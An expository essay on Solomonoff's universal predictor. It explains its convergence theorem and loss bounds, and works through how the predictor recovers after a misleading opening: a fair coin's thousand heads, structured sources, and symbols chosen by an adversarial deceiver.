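# Convergence of Universal Induction under Misleading Early Data

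## What Solomonoff's predictor is and what its convergence theorem promises

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed from about 1960 onwards. It describes an idealised predictor that reads a sequence of symbols one at a time and, before each one, assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. The predictor averages the forecasts of an enormous class of hypotheses, giving more weight to simpler ones. In 1978, Solomonoff proved that its forecasts converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data.

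The theorem concerns the long run, but early data can mislead the predictor. A fair coin can land heads twenty times in a row. A machine that will switch from 1s to 0s at the thousandth step prints only 1s until then. The exact form of the theorem determines how much error such a start can cause, how long the error can last and whether it ever becomes permanent.

### Sources and computable measures

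Solomonoff's predictor works on sequences of 0s and 1s. At each step it has a finite string x of past symbols and must give probabilities for the next one. Many other problems fit this format. For example, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, treat classification as sequence prediction by writing each item's features and its label alternately in one long string.

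The source, μ, is the true probability measure that generates the data. For each finite string x, μ(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1) because every sequence that begins with x continues with either 0 or 1. The probability that symbol b follows x is μ(b|x) = μ(xb)/μ(x). For a fair coin, every string of length n has probability 2^(−n). A source can also be deterministic, with all its probability on one infinite sequence, such as the binary digits of π.

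A measure μ is computable if an algorithm can calculate μ(x) to any desired accuracy. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) defines this as returning, for every string x and every s, a fraction within 2^(−s) of μ(x). The measure for a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 is computable, but the measure for a coin whose bias has digits that no algorithm can generate is not. Because there are only countably many algorithms, there are only countably many computable measures, so a weighted sum can include them all.

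### From programs to a mixture

Fix a universal Turing machine, the reference machine. It reads a program bit by bit from one tape and writes output symbols on another, and it never erases what it has written. Now feed it coin flips in place of a program. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Any particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

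A program is minimal here if its output no longer begins with x once the program's last bit is dropped. Solomonoff (2003) explains in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* that this condition prevents double counting. A ten-bit program adds 1/1024 to the sum and a twenty-bit program adds about a millionth, so strings with short descriptions get high probability.

The same predictor also has a Bayesian form. Let K(ν), the complexity of a hypothesis ν, be the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that specifies ν on the reference machine. A self-delimiting program marks its own end, so no such program is the beginning of another, and it follows that the numbers 2^(−K(ν)) add up to at most 1. They can therefore serve as prior weights:

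M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x), summed over all hypotheses ν.

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, traces these weights to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data and to Occam's razor, which favours the simpler ones. Hutter also notes that the program form and the mixture form agree to within a constant factor, and writers use whichever is more convenient.

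The predicted probability that b follows x is M(b|x) = M(xb)/M(x). This ratio is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, each with posterior weight 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)/M(x). A hypothesis that assigned the data a low probability loses weight relative to the others, and one that assigned the data probability zero has weight zero from then on.

The sum runs over the lower-semicomputable semimeasures, a class that includes all computable measures. Leonid Levin adopted this larger class because no algorithm can list exactly the computable measures. No general test can tell whether a given program computes a measure or gets stuck on some input. In a semimeasure, the probabilities of a string's two continuations may sum to less than the probability of the string. Lower-semicomputable means that an algorithm can produce rising estimates that converge to the right value, though without indicating how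 far they still have to rise. An algorithm can list this larger class, and M belongs to it.

M is not a measure. Some programs print x and then run forever without printing another symbol, so M(x0) + M(x1) is smaller than M(x). Solomonoff divided M(x0) and M(x1) by their sum, so that the two probabilities add up to one. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, regards the semimeasures as mainly a formal device, and asks why anyone who accepts an incomputable predictor should not mix the computable measures instead. The choice between mixing semimeasures and mixing measures hardly matters for convergence, because the proof uses a property that both mixtures have.

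Any predictor that converges to correct forecasts on every computable sequence, as M does, must be incomputable. For any forecasting algorithm, we can build a sequence by always choosing as the next symbol one to which the algorithm has just given probability at most one half. The sequence is computable because the algorithm is, but the algorithm never converges to correct forecasts on it. Sterkenburg traces this argument to Hilary Putnam's 1963 critique of inductive logic.

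### A mixture of four hypotheses

A toy version with four hypotheses shows the machinery at work. The complexities are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

- "All ones": every symbol is 1. Complexity 1 bit, prior weight 1/2.
- "Fair coin": each symbol is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. Complexity 2 bits, weight 1/4.
- "Alternating": 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Complexity 3 bits, weight 1/8.
- "Switch": four 1s, then 0s for ever. Complexity 3 bits, weight 1/8.

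Suppose the data are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. The table gives the posterior weights after each symbol and the mixture's forecast for the next.

| Seen so far | All ones | Fair coin | Alternating | Switch | Probability that next is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.786 |
| 11 | 0.727 | 0.091 | 0 | 0.182 | 0.955 |
| 111 | 0.762 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.190 | 0.976 |
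| 1111 | 0.780 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.793 |
| 11110 | 0 | 0.059 | 0 | 0.941 | 0.029 |
| 111101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

If the source is the fair coin, the correct forecast is 0.5 in every row. The mixture's forecast is off by almost 0.3 after four 1s and by 0.47 after the fifth symbol, when "switch" briefly holds nearly all the weight. The next symbol eliminates "switch", and the forecast is exactly right from then on. The full mixture updates its weights by the same rule, but it is never left with a single hypothesis, because others always fit whatever has occurred.

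### Dominance, and a cap on the extra loss

Everything M guarantees comes from one inequality. M(x) is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and for a computable source μ one of the terms is 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x). The whole sum can't be smaller than one of its parts, so for every string x

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

This property is called dominance, and Solomonoff (1978), in *Complexity-based induction systems*, credits Levin with the result. K depends on the reference machine, but changing the machine alters K by at most a constant that is the same for all objects. The bounds that follow from dominance therefore hold up to a constant that depends on the reference machine, and a badly chosen machine can make that constant large.

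To turn dominance into a statement about prediction, count the errors in log loss: minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. A forecast of 1/2 costs one bit, a forecast of 1/1024 costs ten, and a forecast of 1 costs nothing. The losses over a sequence add up neatly, because the product of the step-by-step forecasts is the probability of the whole string. M's total loss on x is thus −log2 M(x), the source's is −log2 μ(x), and the extra loss of M over the source is

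log2 (μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ).

Suppose the source takes 100 bits to describe. However long the sequence, M loses at most 100 bits more than a forecaster who knew the true probabilities from the start. M could reach that limit in just ten symbols, by giving each a probability of 1/1024 when its true probability was 1, but its total loss on the symbols after that could then be no greater than the forecaster's.

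This bound is deterministic. It holds for every sequence at every length, and any computable measure can replace μ, whether or not that measure generated the data. The toy mixture reaches the bound exactly on 111101, where its total loss is 8 bits and the coin's is 6. The difference of 2 bits is the coin's complexity.

The result is stronger for a deterministic source. The source itself has no loss, so M's total loss is at most K(μ) bits. M loses at least one bit each time it gives a probability of one half or less to the symbol that actually comes next, so this can happen at most K(μ) times in the infinite future. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, point out that one could not hope for a better bound with binary symbols, since each symbol carries at most one bit of information about the source.

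### The convergence theorem

A small extra loss does not by itself show that M's forecasts are close to the source's, because M can lose on some symbols and gain on others. Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 deals with the forecasts directly. At each step take the gap between M's probability and the source's for each of the two symbols, square the gaps and add them. Sum over all steps, without end, and average over the sequences that the source generates. For any computable source,

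E Σ_t Σ_b (M(b|x) − μ(b|x))² ≤ K(μ) ln 2,

where x is the string before step t. Solomonoff counted only the gap for the symbol 1, which halves the constant, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the theorem in that form.

Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets out the proof in a few lines. Write y for the source's probability of a 1 at some step and z for the predictor's. A standard inequality gives

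2(y − z)² ≤ y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)).

The left side is the squared error over both symbols. The right side is the relative entropy, which is the average extra loss at that step under the source, in natural-logarithm units. When we sum the right sides over the steps, the logarithms of the step-by-step ratios add up to the logarithm of the ratio for the whole string. Averaged over the source's sequences, the total is therefore the average of ln(μ(x)/M(x)). By dominance this logarithm is at most K(μ) ln 2 on every string, so its average is too, and the expected total squared error is at most K(μ) ln 2. Hutter works with normalised forecasts; Solomonoff reports that Peter Gács proved the theorem for the raw semimeasure as well, with a larger constant.

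When K(μ) is 100 bits, the right-hand side is about 69. Each step on which M's probability for a 1 is off by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.02 to the bounded sum, so the expected number of such steps over an infinite sequence is below 3,500. For a process as simple as a fair coin, K(μ) is small on any natural reference machine, so the expected number of such steps is also small.

Hutter stresses that the theorem requires neither independent observations nor a stationary process, meaning one whose statistical behaviour does not drift. Most results in statistics require one or the other. Here, the next symbol may depend on the entire past, and the rule that generates it may change at a fixed date. Solomonoff imagined a system that answers questions about algebra until its errors are small and then faces questions about linguistics. The theorem still applies because a source that covers both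 subjects has a longer description, and the larger K(μ) allows for new errors after the switch.

The convergence theorem does assume that the source is computable. Hutter considers this assumption nearly harmless, arguing that a physical system no algorithm could model would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, the view that algorithms capture everything mechanically calculable. Sterkenburg objects that this is an inductive assumption like any other, and that it rests on a claim about nature that is hard to evaluate. His objection seems right, but it does not affect the extra-loss bound, which compares M with a computable predictor on whatever data arrive. If the source is not computable, however, the bound gives no reason to expect M's predictions to converge to the truth.

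Even when the source is computable, the theorem bounds only the average total error over the source's sequences, weighted by their probability. If an opening has probability one in a thousand, only a thousandth of the error that follows it enters the average, so the theorem alone allows an expected total after that opening of a thousand times K(μ) ln 2. Hutter has a sharper result for the squared Hellinger distance, a closely related measure of error. The probability that the total exceeds K(μ) ln 2 by more than c is at most e^(−c/2), or about 1 in 22,000 for c = 20. But this probability is taken over all of the source's sequences, so it gives little assurance to someone who has already seen a rare opening.

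The theorem also implies that M's forecasts converge to the source's with probability one. Convergence can still fail on a set of sequences with total probability zero, and these sequences need not look unusual. Chernov and colleagues note that M can keep oscillating around the true probabilities even on some Martin-Löf random sequences, the infinite sequences that pass every effective statistical test for the source.

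The theorem also reveals very little about when errors occur, because it bounds only the total squared error. When observations are independent and identically distributed, as with coin flips, statisticians can say that the error after n observations is typically of order 1/√n. Chernov and colleagues observe that M's generality rules out useful statements of this sort about a particular n. Solomonoff wrote in 2003 that, since the total is finite, the errors on individual bits must shrink faster than 1/n. That is too strong if it is meant to hold at every position. If the squared error is 1/k² at position 2^k for each positive integer k, and zero everywhere else, the total is about 1.64. Yet at position 2^20, roughly the millionth symbol, the squared error is 1/400, more than two thousand times 1/n.

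### How an opening can mislead

Call the symbols seen so far the opening, x, and the symbols that follow the continuation, y. An opening is misleading if M's forecasts after it are far from the source's. To follow what happens next it helps to have a measure of how untypical the opening is. This is the randomness deficiency,

d(x) = log2 (M(x)/μ(x)).

Chernov and colleagues motivate the deficiency d(x) = log2(M(x)/μ(x)) through codes. The best code for data from μ spends about −log2 μ(x) bits on x, while −log2 M(x) is close to the length of the shortest description of x. The deficiency is therefore roughly the number of bits that the shortest description saves over the code for μ. Large savings are rare. At any fixed length, the average of M(x)/μ(x) under μ is at most 1, so the chance of a deficiency of ten bits or more is at most 1 in 1,024. Dominance means that d(x) is never below −K(μ).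 An infinite sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ exactly when the deficiencies of its prefixes stay bounded.

The deficiency is also the extra loss with its sign reversed, which makes for simple bookkeeping. The extra loss on the whole string xy is −d(xy), and the part already incurred on x is −d(x). Subtract, and the extra loss still to come on the continuation is

d(x) − d(xy).

In the toy mixture with the fair coin as source, d(1111) = log2((41/64)/(1/16)) ≈ 3.36 bits. The mixture is ahead of the true source by this amount because it gave 1s a high probability and the coin happened to produce them. After the continuation 01, the deficiency is −2 bits, so the extra loss on those two symbols is 3.36 + 2 = 5.36 bits. This is more than the coin's complexity of 2 bits, but the cap still holds because it applies to the whole sequence, where the net loss is 2 bits. In general, a predictor that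 gets ahead of the true source by chance can later lose its whole lead plus up to K(μ) more bits.

How does a false hypothesis come to outweigh the source? By the rule for posterior weights, the odds in favour of a rival ν over the source μ after the opening x are

2^(K(μ) − K(ν)) × ν(x)/μ(x).

Either factor can be large. The ratio ν(x)/μ(x) is large when the opening is improbable under the source and the rival fits it well. For example, suppose a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. The rival "all ones" starts with odds of 2 to 1 over the coin, gains a factor of 16 from the data and ends at 32 to 1. In this case the data are unrepresentative of the source, which shows up in the deficiency.

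The other possibility is an opening that is probable under the source but that a simpler rival also fits. This happens in the same row of the table, 1111, if the source is "switch" instead of the coin. The opening now has probability 1, but "all ones" fits it equally well, so the odds between the two stay at the prior's 4 to 1 in favor of "all ones". The mixture therefore gives the next 1 a probability of 0.793, when the true probability is zero. The deficiency of the opening is −0.64 bits, so no test for this source could reject it. The next symbol is 0, and the loss on it is 2.27 bits. The extra loss over the entire remaining sequence, including that 0, is 2.36 bits, which is within the source's complexity of 3 bits.

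## A fair coin that opens with a thousand heads

A fair coin lands heads a thousand times in a row with probability 2^(−1000), about 1 in 10^301. Solomonoff's convergence theorem is almost useless after such an opening, because it bounds an average in which the opening has that tiny weight. Let x be the string of a thousand 1s, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and suppose the coin behaves normally from then on. The source's loss is exactly one bit per flip throughout. A learner's extra loss after the opening and the time its forecasts stay wrong depend on which hypotheses it mixes.

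### A Bayesian with two hypotheses

The simplest learner gives prior weight 1/2 to "fair" and 1/2 to "99% heads". Each head multiplies the odds in favour of "99% heads" by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, which adds log2 1.98 = 0.9855 bits to the log odds. After a thousand heads, the log odds are 985.5 bits, and the learner predicts heads with probability 0.99.

Now the fair flips begin. A head adds another 0.9855 bits to the log odds, but a tail changes them by log2(0.01/0.5) = −5.6439 bits. On average a flip changes them by

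(0.9855 − 5.6439)/2 = −2.329 bits,

so the two hypotheses are level again after about 985.5/2.329 ≈ 423 flips. Chance moves this date only a little. The change at a single flip has a standard deviation of 3.31 bits, which over 423 flips comes to about 68 bits, or some 29 flips either way.

The learner recovers abruptly. Suppose heads and tails turn up equally often after the opening. After 420 of these later flips, the log odds are still 7.2 bits, or about 150 to 1 in favor of the wrong hypothesis, and the forecast is 0.987. Ten flips later, the log odds are −16 bits and the forecast is 0.500 to three decimal places.

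Chernov and colleagues note that for any Bayesian mixture, the total future extra loss is at most −log2 w(x), where w(x) is the posterior weight of the source after the opening. Here w(x) = 1/(1 + 2^985.5), so the bound is 985.5 bits. This learner's loss approaches the bound, because its extra loss on a continuation y is log2 w(xy) − log2 w(x), and w(xy) approaches 1 as fair flips accumulate.

### Laplace's rule

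After h heads in n flips, Laplace's rule assigns probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the coin's bias assigns the same probabilities. After the opening thousand heads, the probability of another head under the rule is 1001/1002 ≈ 0.999.

If m more flips contain m/2 heads, the forecast exceeds one half by

(1001 + m/2)/(1002 + m) − 1/2 = 500/(1002 + m).

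This falls to 0.05 after 8,998 further flips, when 1002 + m = 10,000, and to 0.01 after 48,998. The rule adjusts gradually because it never discards a hypothesis that has fallen far behind. The thousand heads stay in the count, and later flips can only dilute their effect.

| Fair flips since the opening | Two-hypothesis Bayesian: forecast for heads | Laplace's rule: forecast for heads |
|---|---|---|
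| 0 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| 420 | 0.987 | 0.852 |
| 430 | 0.500 | 0.849 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 9,000 | 0.500 | 0.550 |

During the opening, the rule's successive forecasts for heads are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 1000/1001. Their product is 1/1001, so the rule loses log2 1001 ≈ 9.97 bits. The source loses 1,000 bits, so the rule is about 990 bits ahead when the fair flips begin.

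The rule assigns probability h! t!/(h + t + 1)! to a whole sequence with h heads and t tails. If 9,000 fair flips follow the opening and half of them are heads, h is 5,500 and t is 4,500. The rule's total loss is then about 9,934 bits against the source's 10,000, so its lead has shrunk by 924 bits to 66. The rule later loses the rest of its lead and keeps falling behind, though very slowly, because a uniform spread over all biases puts no positive weight on a bias of exactly one half. If the flips after the opening continue to split evenly, by the millionth flip the rule has lost about 999 bits more than the source since the opening.

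### The universal predictor

M mixes many more hypotheses, and one of them fits these data almost perfectly: "1,000 heads, then a fair coin". This is a restart hypothesis, meaning one that reproduces or ignores the opening and applies a new rule from a stated time on. Call it ρ. It gives the opening probability 1 and every continuation y of m flips probability 2^(−m). M therefore satisfies

M(xy) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ)) × 2^(−m).

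M's loss on the continuation is log2 M(x) − log2 M(xy). The first term is at most zero because M(x) is at most 1, and the second adds at most K(ρ) + m bits. The source loses m bits on the same flips, so after the opening M loses at most K(ρ) bits more than the source, however many flips follow.

A program that specifies ρ on the reference machine needs the number 1,000 and fixed instructions to print that many 1s and then toss a fair coin. So K(ρ) ≤ K(1000) + c, where c is the length of the fixed instructions. K(n) is at most 2 log2 n plus a constant, which for n = 1,000 is 19.9 bits plus a constant. For example, writing each of the ten binary digits of 1,000 twice and ending with the pair 01 takes 22 bits. M therefore loses at most about 20 bits plus a constant, while the other two learners lose nearly a thousand. The constant depends on the reference machine, and comparing these losses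 is meaningful only on a machine where c is far below 1,000.

M cannot avoid a loss of this kind. No string of the form "n heads, then a tail" is the beginning of another, so M's probabilities for these strings add up to at most 1. An algorithm can also approximate those probabilities from below. Chernov and colleagues use these two facts to show that M gives the string for n a probability of at most a constant times 2^(−K(n)). M's loss on the first tail after n heads is therefore K(n) bits, up to a constant.

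M contains a restart hypothesis for every n, with weight about 2^(−K(n)), and conditioning on the data picks out the right one, so nobody has to guess in advance that the odd behaviour will stop at flip 1,000.

Suppose the two-hypothesis Bayesian also considers one such hypothesis, "1,000 heads, then a fair coin", with a prior weight of 2^(−20), about one in a million, leaving the other two weights practically unchanged. "99% heads" gives the opening a probability of 0.99^1000 = 2^(−14.5), while the restart hypothesis gives it probability 1. After the opening, the log odds in favour of "99% heads" over the restart hypothesis are only −1 − 14.5 + 20 = 4.5 bits. Each fair flip reduces them by 2.329 bits on average, so two flips are enough on average to make the odds even, compared with 423 without the restart hypothesis.

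M ends up forecasting the right probabilities even though almost none of its posterior weight is on the plain fair coin μ, which generated the data. From flip 1,001 onwards, μ and ρ make identical forecasts, so later flips cannot change the odds between them, which remain at 2^(1000 + K(μ) − K(ρ)) to 1 in favour of ρ. Because μ has so little weight, the limit −log2 w(x), which the two-hypothesis Bayesian reaches exactly, allows M a loss of about 1,000 bits and is therefore of little use for it.

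### What the loss implies about recovery time

A bound on loss does not determine how many flips a learner needs to recover, as the two computable learners show. The two-hypothesis Bayesian loses 985.5 bits after the opening and recovers in about 423 flips. Laplace's rule loses only slightly more but takes about 9,000 flips to come within 0.05 of one half. Most of its loss comes in small amounts over a long period, while the Bayesian loses large amounts over a short one.

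For M, a limit on the loss does limit how often large errors occur. The figures here use M's normalised forecasts, since normalising can only lower the loss. Whenever M forecasts heads with probability 0.99 or more on a fair flip, it loses at least 2.329 bits more than the source on average. If the total excess loss is limited to 20 bits, the expected number of such flips is below nine, and each extra bit in the constant raises that limit by 0.43. A forecast of 0.6 adds only about 0.029 bits on average, so the same 20 bits allow about 680 expected flips on which the forecast is off by 0.1 or more, and each extra bit in the constant allows another 34. By this standard, the guarantee for M is weaker than what the two-hypothesis Bayesian achieves.

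Neither the convergence theorem nor the bound specifies when these flips occur. A long enough run of heads could pull M's forecasts away from 1/2 again much later.

### The cost of an untypical opening

The calculation for M relied on a hypothesis made to fit the opening. Chernov and colleagues prove that M contains a suitable substitute for every computable source and every opening. Recall that d(x) = log2(M(x)/μ(x)) is the randomness deficiency. For every continuation y,

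log2 (μ(y|x)/M(y|x)) = d(x) − d(xy) ≤ K(μ) + K(⌈d(x)⌉) + c,

where ⌈d(x)⌉ is the deficiency rounded up to a whole number and c depends only on the reference machine.

The bound on future error depends on the deficiency through the term K(⌈d(x)⌉), which measures the deficiency's complexity rather than its size. Apart from a constant, a deficiency of a thousand bits adds at most about 20 bits to the bound, and one of a million bits at most about 40. After a thousand heads, d(x) is 1,000 bits minus a constant, because "all heads" is a simple hypothesis and so M(x) is not small. K(μ) is also constant for a fair coin, so the theorem gives the same result as the restart hypothesis.

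Chernov and colleagues describe the theorem as a variant of a "deficiency conservation theorem" and say they do not know who found it first. Andrej Muchnik had proved the fair-coin case as a step in unpublished work, and Alexander Shen had put a more general version into unfinished lecture notes.

The proof takes a source and boosts its probabilities wherever an opening has been very untypical. Let S be the set of strings whose deficiency exceeds a fixed whole number d. For every string z in S, M(z) is more than 2^d times μ(z).

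Such strings are rare under the source. Among the strings in S that have no shorter beginning in S, none is the beginning of another, so their M-probabilities add up to at most 1. Their μ-probabilities are more than 2^d times smaller, so they add up to at most 2^(−d). This sum is the probability that a sequence from the source ever enters S. The textbook *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness* (Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin, 2017) proves the same bound in a lemma used to derive a complexity test for random sequences.

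Because the source μ gives S probability at most 2^(−d), we can define a new hypothesis ν that gives 2^d μ(z) to each string z that is in S or continues a string in S, and zero probability to the set of sequences that never enter S. The total is at most 2^d × 2^(−d) = 1, so ν is a semimeasure. An algorithm given μ and d can list the members of S, since it can approximate M from below and calculate μ. Therefore ν is lower-semicomputable, and its complexity is at most K(μ) + K(d) plus a constant.

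M dominates ν like any other hypothesis in the mixture. If x is in S, then

M(xy) ≥ 2^(−K(μ) − K(d) − c) × 2^d μ(xy).

Now choose d to be the largest whole number below d(x). Then x is in S, and 2^d is at least half of M(x)/μ(x). Substitute this for 2^d and divide both sides by M(x). What remains is

M(y|x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ) − K(d) − c − 1) × μ(y|x),

which is the theorem, once the constant absorbs the last few bits.

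The boosted hypothesis ν serves the same purpose as ρ, but its description does not specify the opening. It covers every opening whose deficiency exceeds d, such as a thousand heads or the first thousand binary digits of π, and gives the same forecasts as μ after each one. The only new information in its description is the threshold d, so the bound includes the complexity of d but no term for the opening.

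The theorem also limits how far later data can reduce a deficiency. Since d(xy) ≥ d(x) − K(μ) − K(⌈d(x)⌉) − c, a coin sequence that opens with a thousand heads keeps a deficiency of at least about 980 bits, less a constant, at every later time, so the whole string remains atypical even after a million ordinary flips.

The deficiency does not have to rise either. In an exercise, Shen and colleagues ask the reader to show that after any string, at least one of the two possible next symbols does not increase it. This holds because M(x0) + M(x1) is at most M(x), while μ(x0) + μ(x1) equals μ(x), so the ratio of M to μ cannot rise for both symbols. By always choosing such a symbol, we can continue the thousand heads to an infinite sequence that is Martin-Löf random for the fair coin and whose deficiency stays forever in a band about 20 bits wide, plus a constant.

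Along any Martin-Löf random sequence the deficiency is bounded, and Chernov and colleagues observe that the bound on future loss then does not grow with the length of the opening. Shen and colleagues prove that the deficiency tends to infinity along any sequence that is not random for the source, such as heads forever.

### When the opening identifies the source

For a fair coin K(μ) is negligible, but many sources have long descriptions. Chernov and colleagues give the example of a sequence that repeats one complicated picture. The source is as complex as the picture, so K(μ) may be millions of bits, but any sensible predictor should expect the picture to repeat after seeing it a few times. The opening already contains the information in the picture, so a good bound should not count it again.

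Replacing K(μ) with K(μ|x), the length of the shortest program that outputs μ when given x as an extra input, does not solve the problem. Suppose a source prints l zeros and then 1s forever, and let x be the l zeros. A program given x can count its symbols to find l, which determines the source, so K(μ|x) is bounded by a constant. The deficiency is also bounded, since x has probability 1 under the source and M(x) is not small. But the next symbol is a 1, and M's loss on it is about K(l) bits, by the argument about runs of heads that end in a tail.

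The program used where its input stopped. A predictor lacks this information, because it reads the sequence one symbol at a time and passes through every length. Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, explain the difference with directions for a driver on a long road. "Nth exit" takes about log2 N bits. "The first exit after the first bridge" takes a fixed number of bits, however far away the bridge is. "The last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver would have to turn off before seeing the bridge.

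*Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov and Hutter, 2005) introduced a complexity that respects this restriction, and the 2007 paper with Schmidhuber develops it. The definition uses a machine with two input tapes, one for a program p and one for the data. Neither tape has an end marker, so where the machine stops reading can depend only on what it has already read. The complexity K*(μ|x*) is the length of the shortest p with which the machine outputs μ after reading some beginning of x. A program that works for x also works for any longer string that begins with x, because the machine never reads the added symbols. Further data therefore cannot raise the complexity, which is why Chernov and colleagues call it monotone in its condition.

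With this complexity the replacement works. For every computable source, opening and continuation,

log2 (μ(y|x)/M(y|x)) ≤ K*(μ|x*) + K(⌈d(x)⌉) + c.

The proof again boosts μ on strings of high deficiency, but the weights now vary with the length of the shortest program that can identify μ from the symbols read so far. K*(μ|x*) exceeds K(μ) by at most a constant, so the new bound is at least as good as the old one up to a constant. For the source that prints l zeros and then 1s, the new bound correctly gives K(l) bits, because a machine that has read only zeros can't determine from them when to stop.

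The gain is clear for a source that endlessly repeats the block 0^n 1, which is n zeros followed by a 1. A program describing this source must specify n, so K(μ) is about K(n), and the bound in terms of K(μ) never falls below that. If the opening x is the first complete block, a machine can find n by counting zeros until it reaches the 1. This takes only a fixed instruction, so K*(μ|x*) is a constant.

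The deficiency term is also small. The source is deterministic and gives x probability 1, so d(x) = log2 M(x), which is −K(n) up to a constant. Describing this number takes K(K(n)) bits. The whole bound therefore falls from about K(n) to about K(K(n)), because the sharper bound does not count again the K(n) bits of loss that M already incurred at the first 1. For a typical n near one million, K(n) is between roughly 20 and 40 bits, and a number no larger than 40 takes at most 2 log2 40 ≈ 11 bits to describe, plus a constant.

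The sharper bound is no better for the thousand heads, because a fair coin already has a short description and the rest of the bound comes from the deficiency.

Chernov and colleagues also defined their complexity through listable sets of triples (program, data, output) instead of machines, and conjectured that the two definitions agree up to a constant. Andreev and colleagues later disproved this by constructing cases in which the set version stays bounded while the machine version grows without limit. The loss bound still holds, because Chernov and colleagues proved it for the set version, which never exceeds the machine version by more than a constant.

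## An opening written by a deceiver

The thousand heads came from a fair coin, by bad luck. Now suppose that someone chooses the first l symbols to mislead the predictor, and that a computable source μ generates everything after them. The deceiver may know exactly how M works and have unlimited computing power. For example, the deceiver can always write the symbol to which M gives the lower probability. M then loses at least one bit per symbol, or at least a million bits over a million symbols. The loss that matters now is M's loss on the symbols that μ generates.

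Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't help with an opening written by a deceiver, because it gives almost no weight to openings that μ rarely produces, and a deceiver can produce them at will. The bound based on randomness deficiency holds for individual openings, but it is useless when μ gives the opening probability zero, because the deficiency is then infinite. For example, a source that prints only 1s gives probability zero to every opening that contains a 0.

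### A bound for every opening

A different bound covers all of these cases. For every computable source μ, every opening x of length l and every continuation y,

log2 (μ(y|x)/M(y|x)) ≤ K(μ|x) + K(l) + c,

where c depends only on the reference machine. Chernov and Hutter, who prove it as their first theorem, credit the statement to a problem in Hutter's textbook *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The left side is again M's extra loss on the continuation. On the right are the complexity of the source given the opening and the complexity of the opening's length, but the probability of x does not appear at all.

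The restart hypothesis "print x, then follow μ" shows why such a bound is plausible. Its description has to contain x, so its complexity is about K(x) + K(μ|x), and K(x) may be a million bits. By dominance, M's total loss on the opening and the continuation exceeds the source's loss on the continuation by at most this complexity. But M has already lost −log2 M(x) bits on the opening, which is close to K(x). Subtracting this loss to bound the excess on the continuation alone removes nearly all of the million bits.

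The published proof makes the subtraction exact by using M itself, in place of a printed copy of x, to handle the opening. For a fixed l, define a hypothesis ψ that follows M for the first l symbols and then starts a fresh mixture. If z is a string of at least l symbols, with u its first l symbols and v the rest, then

ψ(z) = M(u) × Σ 2^(−K(ν|u)) ν(v), summed over all hypotheses ν.

The probability of a shorter string is the sum of ψ over all its extensions to length l. The weights in the fresh mixture depend on u, so a hypothesis that is easy to describe given the opening gets a large weight.

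ψ belongs to M's mixture because it is a semimeasure and an algorithm given l can approximate it from below. It is a semimeasure because, for each u, the weights 2^(−K(ν|u)) add up to at most 1. The algorithm approximates M and every ν from below, and it raises the weights towards their true values as it finds shorter programs for each ν. The only number it has to be given is l, so K(ψ) is at most K(l) plus a constant.

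Dominance now gives M(xy) ≥ 2^(−K(ψ)) ψ(xy). One term of the fresh mixture is the source's own rule for the continuation, with weight at least 2^(−K(μ|x)) up to a constant factor. If we keep only that term,

M(xy) ≥ 2^(−K(l) − K(μ|x) − c) × M(x) × μ(y|x).

Dividing both sides by M(x) and taking logarithms gives the theorem. Because of the division, the bound doesn't depend on how improbable the opening was under M, so a deceiver whose opening caused M a million bits of loss gains no advantage from that loss afterwards.

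The proof uses μ only through its forecasts after x. Chernov and colleagues note that it is therefore enough for an algorithm to approximate the continuation's probabilities from below, and that the process behind the whole sequence may be incomputable. The bound can therefore apply even when the deceiver consults M and so isn't following any algorithm, and it doesn't require a description of the deceiver's method.

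### A million deceptive symbols

Since K(l) is at most 2 log2 l plus a constant, a million deceptive symbols add at most about 40 bits to the information needed to learn the source, and a trillion add at most about 80, plus a constant in each case. The deceiver also cannot make the source itself harder to learn, because K(μ|x) exceeds K(μ) by at most a constant for any x.

The bound also limits the forecast errors, by the same conversion as in Solomonoff's theorem. With the 40 bits, the expected number of steps on which the forecast is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 1,390, and each further bit raises this limit by 35.

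These steps may come long after the opening. A deceiver can write a distant date into the opening, which shortens the description of every hypothesis in which the data change on that date. M may then make errors around that date, even after a long run of accurate forecasts. These errors still count towards the same total.

An opening can also help prediction, as the first copy of a repeated picture does. For example, x could be a million-bit program with no shorter description, and the continuation could be the program's output. K(μ) is then about a million bits, but the whole bound is about 40 bits plus a constant.

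Forty bits is a modest loss for a predictor that sees every symbol. Chernov and colleagues warn that the same loss can matter much more when feedback is sparse. A learner that finds out only whether its guess was right may have to try the possibilities one by one, and can then make on the order of 2^K errors instead of K. With 2 log2 l in the exponent, the bound grows like l², which is a trillion errors for a million symbols.

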